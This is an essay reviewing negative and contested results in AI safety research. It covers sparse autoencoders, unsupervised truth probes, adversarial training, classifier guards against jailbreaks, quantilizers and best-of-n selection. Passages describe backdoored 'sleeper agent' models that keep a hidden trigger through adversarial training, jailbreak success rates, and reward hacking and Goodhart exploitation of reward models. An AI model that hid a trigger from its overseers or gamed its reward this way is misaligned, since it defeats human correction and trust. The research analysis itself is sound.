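In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had released a widely used set of SAEs called Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The detector had to work on unfamiliar prompts, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

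The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The researchers trained on 4,046 labelled prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This means it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

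Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They thought a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely than one with thousands of weights to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They also trained SAEs on chat data instead of ordinary text, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Retraining the SAEs from scratch and adjusting the old ones worked about equally well. The SAEs' output was also missing some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations *x̂* did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on *x*, by 0.048 for the original SAEs and 0.039 for an adjusted version.

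The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably over-invested in them, though they didn't call them useless. They also based the decision on other negative results and the difficulty of finding tasks where SAEs clearly beat a baseline.

### What the harmful-prompt result was evidence about

Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail at this task. Or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were partly true, and wrote that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

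Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He expected that even if an SAE perfectly separated a model's activations into concepts people understand, a detector restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, and that harmful intent was a concept people cared about.

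Both points seem right to me-

 and they are compatible. As another commenter pointed out, the linear probe learns from labels for exactly the concept in question, and a detector built on SAE features can use only part of the same information. Losing such a contest is weak evidence that the features are meaningless. It is much better evidence that developers who have labelled examples and want a detector should use a linear probe.

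Marks suggested a test that more closely matches the purpose of SAEs, in which people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his collaborators had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features related to gender, without needing any data in which gender did not predict profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

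Other researchers have had the same experience with baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAEs sometimes beat other detectors on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also looked promising for finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns, but simple methods gave similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly tricked by promising results, and that the gains disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

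The DeepMind team did find SAEs useful for spotting a flaw in their data. In an early version, some of the harmless prompts were questions, but none of the harmful ones were. The team noticed this because an SAE feature that responded to question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### Simple methods win at steering

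People wanted to use SAEs for *steering* as well as for detecting concepts. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that its answers involve a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2.

Another language model gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it included the concept, addressed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An answer with a zero in any category scores 0, so a model that just repeats the word "baseball" scores 0.

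SAEs scored 0.165 on average. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615. Even a simple steering method, which subtracts the average activations for text without the concept from the average for text with it, scored 0.239. SAEs also did badly at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.914 for a classifier that only counted words.

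The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the model with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 on the model with 9 billion, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that this version of the method would do better on larger models.

However, Wu and colleagues noted that the poor results were at least partly due to the feature labels. To steer a model towards baseball with an SAE, someone has to know which of the SAE's thousands of features represents baseball. A language model had written the benchmark's labels based on text that activated each feature, and these labels tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

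They tried to correct for this by using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So the SAEs contained features that responded to the concepts, but turning those features up still didn't make the model write about the concepts.

### Choosing features by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly affect which words the model writes next, and few do both. In one example, turning up a feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Turning up a different feature, associated with hair, produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

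Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature an *output score*. They prompted the model with the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature, then measured how much more likely the model became to continue with the words associated with that feature. This takes one extra run of the model per feature and needs no labelled examples of the concept.

They then repeated the steering test on the larger model, keeping only features with a high enough output score:

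| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, from Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, from Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, from Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without selection, from Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with output score of at least 0.1, from Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAE scores rose to between two and four times their original values and came close to LoRA's. Selection explains only part of this improvement, since the scores had already risen before Arad and colleagues removed any features. It accounts for 0.253 of the total gain of 0.355 at layer 20 (about 71 per cent), but only 0.083 of 0.330 at layer 31 (about 25 per cent).

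The rest came from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Arad and colleagues thought the cause might be the choice of instructions, which the original team hadn't released, or instability in the ratings. They also used a different language model as the judge. The scores for prompting and LoRA come from the original judge, so SAEs might not come as close to LoRA if the same judge rated everything.

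Selection also makes the test easier. The method drops features with low output scores, so their concepts no longer count towards the average, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all the concepts. The result therefore shows that some features steer well and that we can identify them with little compute, but there may be no suitable feature for the particular concept a developer wants to steer towards.

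To address the problem of labels, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked for features that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag and inactive on others. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these labels, SAE steering roughly matched the reported LoRA score on several of the sites but scored below prompting.

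They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their test has the same limitation. The judge also sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to answers that included the concept. Leaving out the output score reduced performance only modestly, which suggests that good labels can provide much of the same benefit.

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to rank features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ranking methods and found that using more of the top-ranked features didn't consistently improve steering. Beyond a certain number, features that had little effect or made steering worse outweighed the helpful ones.

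### Testing the tests

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real model uses, so it is hard to check whether SAEs find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them into each example. They also gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right sparsity.

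When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs recovered almost none of them. One of these three found only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. If Korznikov and colleagues had tested only one of the other three, recovering the directions might have looked impossible.

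In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones. This is worrying for safety, because the concepts developers most want to find, such as plans to deceive them, may be rare. The problem comes partly from the loss function, since learning a direction that rarely appears improves an SAE's accuracy very little. More data might help, but a different objective seems more promising.

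Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

One of the random baselines was partly trainable. Training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction of length 1 can satisfy this rule and still have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the standard measures are easy to score well on than that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

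Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found further problems with the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. On two of the measures, an SAE's score could fall with more training. One of these two was so noisy that a difference between scores was meaningful only if it was at least 0.083, while the average score was just 0.094. When Chanin compared similar SAEs, the rankings from different measures were almost unrelated.

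Researchers have used such measures to decide which new designs to keep. If the measures are mostly noise for small changes, they may have discarded real improvements and kept useless changes. This somewhat supports the view that SAEs failed because of poor evaluation, although it doesn't show that a better design exists.

As of 2026, the original steering scores for SAEs look too low, because better labels and selection bring them close to LoRA on some concepts. Prompting still works better, and linear probes still detect concepts better when labelled examples exist. The most ambitious hope, a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, may fail in principle because such a list may not exist. Smith and colleagues weren't sure that it does. The more modest hope, that SAEs help people notice things they weren't looking for, has held up better, but SAEs need to be compared with methods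 that do the same thing with fewer resources.

### A probe that looks for consistency

A linear probe needs labels, which are hard to get when people don't know the right answers, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed finding truth inside a model without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

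Their method works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a probe *p* that gives each version a number between 0 and 1, by minimising

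[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

The first term rewards consistency, because the two numbers should add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both answers every time. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the loss is 0 + 0.01. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the models to answer wrongly. This seemed like a promising start on a problem many people had considered purely theoretical.

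Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, then proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal. The probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. A perfect truth detector also has zero loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor it over a probe that detects animals.

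The proof allows the probe to be any function. A linear probe can only use properties that are easy to read from the activations, and truth might be the most prominent of these, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probes often learned to detect which word was there. When they added the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes often learned what Alice thought instead of what was true.

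This objective fails in principle. A better model wouldn't fix the problem, because the model would represent at least as many consistent properties, including what various people believe. But the proof doesn't cover every method that works without labels. Researchers can keep the goal and add assumptions that rule out some of the wrong answers, as they can when inferring values from behaviour.

### A different objective for the same goal

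Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and searched for labels directly. Their method assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in a dataset and looks for the assignment with the highest value of

α × Σ log P(label *i* | all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions),

where the model itself supplies the probabilities and α balances the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that a single concept lies behind all of them. The second part penalises assignments that can't be right, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Without it, labelling everything "true" would do very well, because each label would be easy to predict.

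Wen and colleagues tested the method on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, on questions that invite common misconceptions, and on judging which of two answers is more helpful. Models trained on the method's labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels, and better than models trained on labels from paid human workers. A chat assistant trained using the method also did better than one trained in the same way with human labels.

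The questions about misconceptions are the most relevant of these tests because common beliefs are a consistent alternative to the truth. The method's success on them suggests that it can find the truth even when a consistent wrong answer is available. But the model had probably read many texts that correct these misconceptions. It's less clear whether the method would work on errors that nobody has corrected, which matter most for supervising an AI that knows more than people do.

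The method also fails when the concept isn't already prominent in the model. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the method to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. We would expect this, because nothing in the objective refers to the sun. The objective doesn't refer to truth either, so the method finds truth only if that is the most natural way for the model to sort the statements. The method also has to fit many examples into the model's input at once, which makes it hard to use on long documents. Models that accept longer inputs would ease this problem, but they wouldn't help the method find concepts that aren't prominent.

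A good test of such a method would ensure that the model has learned the right answer. Researchers could train a model on facts about an invented country, along with many texts by invented people who share the same mistakes about it. They could then see whether the method finds the facts or the mistakes, and whether the result changes as the mistaken texts become more common.

### Trying to make a model never describe an injury

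Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, began a project in 2021 to see whether *adversarial training* could make a system extremely reliable. In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that make a system fail, and developers add these to its training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues described the work in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022).

A language model wrote continuations of fan-fiction stories, and a second model, the classifier, was supposed to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because an injury is hard to define precisely, but people usually recognise one. The team wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

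On ordinary stories, a strict threshold reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent, which is still about 30 in a million. Adversarial training didn't reduce this rate any further, but it did make deliberate attacks harder. The time paid workers took to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes to the text, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

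The team later said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. In a 2022 follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, it reported that the project had fallen well short of its aim and some of the remaining failures were glaring. It also said that it hadn't demonstrated a negative result about adversarial training, because poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome.

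This second admission is unusual and useful. The team tried mainly one recipe and one kind of classifier, so it couldn't tell whether the method or its own version of the method was at fault. Trying the same procedure on an easier rule, such as never mentioning a horse, would have helped. If adversarial training had failed there too, the definition of injury couldn't have been the problem.

### What later work on adversarial training found

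In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compared models of different sizes, which Redwood's project did not. Without special training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack, but they learned more from each adversarial example. On every model studied, additional computation still helped attackers more than defenders. The trend suggested that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models, though that is an extrapolation.

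The general design, a classifier that guards another model, has also done better since. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained classifiers to block dangerous scientific information, using examples that language models had written from a list of rules. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. People who spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version found no single jailbreak that worked on all the test questions. Anthropic later invited the public to attack a version online, and a few people got through every level.

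These systems differ from Redwood's in too many ways to tell which change mattered. But they show that guarding a model with a classifier can greatly lower the failure rate, so Redwood's disappointing result depended at least partly on the particulars of its experiment. They don't show that anyone can get the rate close to zero against determined attackers.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found a limit that looks more like one of principle. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared, then used adversarial training to remove the behaviour. The models stopped misbehaving on the adversarial inputs but still misbehaved when the real phrase appeared. Adversarial training corrects failures that someone can produce, so it may leave in place, or even help hide, a failure whose trigger nobody finds. Better attacks would narrow this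 gap, and tools that examine the model's internals might find triggers that attacks miss.

### How often anyone checks

The arguments over SAE steering made progress because other teams repeated the test and changed parts of it. Such repeat tests may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite one runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent.

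Ten papers is a very small sample. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. Navaie classified the papers alone, and he presents the exercise as a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers, each classified by two people. Only two of the ten papers were about interpretability and one about robustness, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about either area on its own.

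The measure also misses checks made after publication. A paper usually appears before anyone outside the team has had a chance to repeat its experiments, so it can rarely cite a replication of itself. The original steering study wouldn't have counted as independently checked under this measure, although at least two other teams have since retested its conclusion. Finding out how often the field checks its results would require following each paper for a few years and looking for later work that repeats its main experiment. For sidelined proposals, it would be especially useful to know how many negative results anyone has tried to reproduce.

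## The diagnostic questions in order, applied to limited optimisation

Nobody has time to retest every sidelined proposal, so researchers need a way to choose between them. The following questions help to work out why an idea failed and whether to try it again:

1. What goal did people judge the idea against: a perfect guarantee, a low failure rate or an improvement on current practice?
2. What kind of evidence stopped the work, or did researchers just move on to something else?
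3. If it was a theorem, which of its assumptions do real systems break? Does a weaker theorem survive without that assumption?
4. If it was a counterexample or a toy result, which feature produced the failure, and do real systems share it?
5. If it was an experiment, did anyone try the strongest version of the idea on a fair test?
6. Would unlimited compute and a perfect optimiser rescue the idea or make it worse?
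7. Which missing condition do people blame, and has it measurably changed?
8. What cheap test would come out differently for a principled failure than for a contingent one, and what result would end the revival?

Most alignment ideas from before 2020 are older than good language models, so anyone who starts with question 7 will find a changed condition and may stop looking. They should first work out whether that condition had anything to do with the failure.

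The answers lead to one of four verdicts on why an idea failed at a particular goal. The failure may be *principled*, *contingent*, or *mixed*, which means that part of it would recur under any conditions and part wouldn't. The verdict is *undetermined* if the evidence fits more than one of these and nobody has run the test that would separate them.

### Picking at random from the best few per cent

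An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that its designers would hate. MIRI's post *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and causes a crash along the way. Limited optimisation means looking for good actions without looking for the best one. The post announced a method for doing this, the *quantilizer*, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, who presented it at a workshop in 2016.

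A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution and picks from that at random.

Suppose a school needs money for a trip, and 1,000 parents each suggest a plan. Most suggest cake sales, but one suggests selling tickets for a concert that will never take place. This would raise the most money, so a maximiser would choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the ten plans that would raise the most, so it chooses the fraud one time in ten. If the school picked a parent's plan at random, it would choose the fraud one time in 1,000. The quantilizer is therefore 1/*q* = 100 times as likely to choose the fraud.

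That is the most it can do. If the base distribution gives action *a* the probability γ(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability *Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. If each action also has a cost *c*(*a*) of zero or more, then

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)/*q* = E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

So the expected cost is at most the base cost divided by *q*. This bound doesn't include the score, so it holds however badly the designers chose the score.

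The bound requires that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that the guarantee disappears if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions gain 1,000 points that the score leaves out, and the other half lose 1,000. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the highest-scoring actions all come from the losing half, the quantilizer loses 1,000 points every time.

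### Ten thousand decisions

A quantilizer does not give a perfect guarantee, since it sometimes picks the fraud. Taylor had the more modest goal of building an agent that does better than the base distribution while keeping its risk within a known multiple of that distribution's risk.

How useful that bound is depends on how many decisions the agent makes. Suppose a person would cause a catastrophe in one of every million decisions. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's probability of causing one is at most 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per decision, which may be acceptable for a single decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the person's total risk is about 1 per cent, but the quantilizer's bounds add up to 1, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. An agent that makes one decision a second reaches 10,000 decisions in less than three hours.

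Adding up the bounds also assumes that each decision causes harm separately from the others. Suppose it takes ten steps to empty a bank account, and a person takes each step one time in 100. If the choices are independent, the person takes all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if each step scores highest when its turn comes, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes all ten every time. MIRI mentioned in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

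The agent can avoid this by ranking whole plans. The bound then applies to the whole ten-step sequence, whose probability is at most 100 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁸. But the agent now chooses from the best 1 per cent only once, so it will improve less on what a person would do.

No other method of choosing actions has a better guarantee if all we know is that the base distribution's expected cost is at most *k*. Suppose a method takes some action *a* more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. All the cost might come from that action, with *c*(*a*) = *k*/γ(*a*). The base distribution's expected cost would then be exactly *k*, while the method's would be more than *k*/*q*. Carey also credits this result to Taylor.

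The result is a limit in principle, but it assumes that the designers know nothing else about the costs. If they drop that assumption, as Dardashti's analysis would suggest, they can do better. For example, the school could tell the quantilizer to leave out anything illegal.

### Why quantilizers stayed on paper

No theorem or failed experiment ended interest in quantilizers, but few people tried to build one. The topic page *Quantilization* on the forum LessWrong lists 19 posts from 2015 to 2025, nine of them from 2023 and 2024. It describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

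Some of them had doubts about quantilizers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designers turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also points out that a quantilizer has no reason to make its successors quantilizers too. More recently, in a reply to a reader published by Forethought, someone who worked on a related proposal said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

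Carey ran one of the few experiments, using three video games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its score measured how far to the right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which players can score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating.

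Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory guaranteed a result only for pinball, so it didn't predict where quantilizers would help.

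The tests probably put the quantilizers at a disadvantage that a modern system needn't share. Carey had no base distribution to sample from, only recordings of people playing, and trained small networks to copy the best recordings. There were 380 recordings of pinball, so the best 1 per cent was about four. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and the proof doesn't cover approximations. By the standards for negative experiments, this was an early implementation without a strong test, so it is weak evidence either way.

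### When high scores are mostly mistakes

The bound limits how much harm a quantilizer does but doesn't guarantee that it does any good. To see how the benefit can disappear, suppose one plan in ten is worth 10 points and the rest are worth nothing. A scorer overrates one plan in 1,000 by 100 points, whether or not the plan is good, and rates the rest correctly.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Most that risk can grow | Average true value |
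|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1 × | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 × | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 × | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 × | 1.0 |

In the last row, the scorer overrated every remaining plan. Only a tenth of these plans are good, the same share as among all plans, so the quantilizer raises the risk by a factor of up to 1,000 for no benefit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as the sum of true value and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but still more common than under any exponential curve, as with gains and losses on the stock market. Their agent picks at random among actions that score above some threshold, so raising the threshold in effect lowers a quantilizer's *q*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail than the true value does, the average true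 value falls back towards the base average as the threshold rises. But if the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit.

Their main target was a different way of keeping an AI close to a base distribution. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/γ), which measures how far the new behaviour *P* has moved from the base γ. Suppose the original model makes an error worth more than 1,000 points once in a billion tries. A new model that does so once in 100 tries raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead makes a million-point error once in 100,000 tries, where the original made one in 10¹⁸, it gains about the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore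 get a very high score with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original.

A quantilizer can't do this, because it limits the probability of each action separately. With *q* = 0.01, an error with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-ten-million chance under the quantilizer. The bound on expected harm therefore holds even with heavy tails, though the benefit may be lost.

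Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models, which score a language model's answers, have heavy tails. In two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the rewards seemed light-tailed. A separate search for text with extreme scores found nothing that a model could use occasionally to gain much reward. A model that used the best result 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

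This is mildly good news for quantilizers, but the theorem about light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not independent of it. For instance, a scorer might be accurate about very good and very bad answers and make large mistakes only about mediocre ones. Strict selection would then pick mediocre answers even though the errors are light-tailed.

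### Best-of-n sampling

In 2015 nobody had a base distribution that covered more than a narrow task. Carey and a student spent about four hours recording games of the hopping robot to get an approximate distribution for that one task. Language models have changed this. A model trained to continue human text can suggest what a person might write or do in a huge range of situations.

Developers often improve a language model's answers by *best-of-n sampling*. They draw *n* answers from the model, score them with a reward model and use the highest-scoring one. This method has a cost bound much like a quantilizer's. An answer *a* can be chosen only if it appears among the *n* samples, which has probability at most *n* × γ(*a*). By the same steps as before, the expected cost is at most *n* times the base cost. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

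The two methods also behave similarly. Best-of-100 chooses an answer from the model's top 1 per cent with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and otherwise usually chooses one from just below. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n*, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The formula gives 3.6 for *n* = 100, compared with log 100 = 4.6 for the quantilizer, but it can be far too high when a model has only a few possible answers.

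Designers can also soften the selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a version in which the system draws *N* answers and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). If scores lie between 0 and 1, the steps of the paper's KL bound also show that selection makes no answer more than *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)e^(−β)) times as likely as before. With *N* = 100 and β = 1, this limit is about 2.7, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-*N*. The choice then depends much less on the score, so the benefit will usually be smaller too.

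Best-of-*n* needs no extra training of the language model, which partly answers the question of how to train a quantilizer. But drawing 100 samples takes about 100 times the computation of drawing one. Developers could avoid the extra computation by training the model to imitate the chosen answers, but the imitation might go wrong in ways the bound doesn't cover.

Later work on best-of-*n* has found the same problems as the theory of quantilizers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the true quality of the chosen answers first rises and then falls as the selection gets stricter. It recommends hedging, which means selecting less strictly than the score alone would favour. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-*n* is easy to exploit when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers. Its remedy is to subtract a penalty from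 the scores of unusual answers. In the school example, such a penalty might have removed the fake concert from the top ten.

Selection, at least, can only choose from what the model already produces, whereas training can teach it new behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through training, selection and changes to prompts. The behaviour each method favours depends on where the scorer's mistakes are, so a defence that works for one method may not work for another.

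The missing condition is therefore only partly met. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that covers many tasks and has a low expected cost. A model that imitates human text also imitates fraudsters and fictional villains. Confirming that it fails less than once in a million tries would take millions of representative samples. Many of the harms of concern also appear only over long tasks, where sampling is slow and harmful results are harder to recognise.

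### What unlimited compute would do

Unlimited compute would remove some practical problems, because the quantilizer could draw any number of samples from the base distribution and rank the actions perfectly by the designers' score. The mistakes in that score would remain, and the bound would still be the base cost divided by *q*.

If sampling took little compute, it would also be easier to choose a very small *q*. In the table above, lowering *q* from 0.01 to 0.001 removes nearly all the benefit and allows ten times the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns, and the designers can't solve this by watching the score, because the score keeps rising.

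A capable quantilizer might also pass its work to a maximiser. MIRI answered that it would avoid this if such delegation were very unlikely under the base distribution. If a person would write a dangerous maximiser once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million. But the base rate depends on the person. Machine learning engineers routinely train programs to maximise a score, so delegating to a maximiser would be ordinary behaviour for a quantilizer that imitates them.

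### A test and a verdict

A test of whether quantilizers are worth reviving should use long tasks, where the theory is weakest. Researchers could give a language model 50-step office tasks on a simulated computer, with a scorer that rewards speed but overlooks deleted files. They would then use this scorer in three ways:

- draw 16 complete attempts at the task and keep the best;
- draw 16 options at every step and take the best one each time;
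- train the model on the score with ordinary reinforcement learning.

If the researchers keep the best complete attempt, files can't disappear more than 16 times as often as when the model works alone. They would still need to find out how much better the model does its job. If they choose at every step, the worst-case factor is 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, so the bound is useless and they have to measure the harm.

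The revival would deserve more money if keeping the best complete attempt achieved most of the improvement from reinforcement learning and deleted far fewer files. The revival should end, at least for long tasks, if complete attempts hardly improved on the unaided model and choosing at every step deleted as many files as reinforcement learning did at the same level of performance. The researchers should write down what counts as "most" and "hardly" before they start.

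For now, quantilizers fail in principle as a way to make a very capable agent safe over an unlimited number of decisions, because risk accumulates and nobody can improve on the factor of 1/*q* without knowing more about the cost function. They also failed as a way to get better single answers at a limited multiple of a known risk, but for a practical reason, the lack of a base distribution. Best-of-*n* already does something very similar, though developers often use it without knowing the base risk.

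### Reviving a dead idea or leaving a live one

Anyone deciding what to retest can make two errors. They can revive an idea that doesn't work, which wastes time and money and can do more damage if people then rely on it. They can also pass over an idea that would have worked. The second error is harder to notice because an experiment that was never run leaves no results to reveal the mistake.

A simple rule is to retest an idea if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that it works, *B* is the benefit if it does and *C* is the cost of the test. Suppose a retest takes 40 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $6,000, and a success would be worth $100,000. The retest is worthwhile if the idea has more than a 6 per cent chance of working.

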